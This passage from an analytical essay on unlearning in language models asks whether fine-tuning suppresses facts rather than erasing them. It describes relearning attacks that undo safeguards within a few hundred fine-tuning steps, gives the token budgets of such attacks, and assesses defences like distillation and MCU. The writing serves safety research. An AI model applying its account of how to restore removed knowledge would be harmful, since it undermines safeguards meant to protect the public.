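A sceptic would say that these difficulties were to be expected, because training on Ben's birthday slightly changes a great many weights that also help to produce other birthdays, other Bens and ordinary English. No group of weights holds only that fact. An unlearning method that must leave everything else intact can't change the shared weights much, so a short run of fine-tuning teaches the model something easier, such as a habit of not answering. The model needs little training to acquire this habit or to lose it. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues that describes fine-tuning as usually adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

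The strongest evidence for this view is the bilingual model that was trained to copy the English-only one. It kept its Korean even though it was given perfect target outputs, which no real unlearning method has. UNDO also supports this view, since its robustness increased only as the researchers damaged and rebuilt more of the network.

A fact spread across many weights is hard to find, but the sceptic's argument doesn't show that it is impossible to remove. A developer who knew how much of each weight was due to Ben's birthday could in principle subtract it all. Deeb and Roger found that two simple methods did remove most of the invented birthdays that a model had learned in fine-tuning. The MCU results also suggest that part of the problem is where current methods make their changes, since moving the changes to other directions made them last longer with little loss of general knowledge.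 It is still unclear whether those changes removed the knowledge or only suppressed it in a way that fine-tuning takes longer to undo, since the theory behind MCU is about how quickly fine-tuning undoes the changes.

Defenders of these methods can reply that slowing an attacker down is useful even if the removed knowledge can be relearned. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. If an attack instead takes thousands of steps and a large collection of specialised text, fewer people can carry it out, and a company that sells fine-tuning has more time to notice. Lee and colleagues expect developers to accept the expense of distillation where robust removal is critical, especially if they already plan to distil a model to make it cheaper to run.

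How much protection this gives depends on the absolute amount of effort an attack takes. The longest attack on the filtered models used 300 million tokens, about one part in 1,800 of their training text. A well-funded group could easily pay for that much training, but collecting the text would be harder. Once the group has the text, it may not need the model to memorise it, because it can put the relevant passages in the prompt. The extra effort also deters nobody if another open model of similar ability still has the knowledge.

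The reply is weakest when the reason for unlearning is a legal duty to erase, which suppression probably does not satisfy. Here the margin over the retrained model matters more than the budget, and a method that only slows relearning should not count as meeting the duty.
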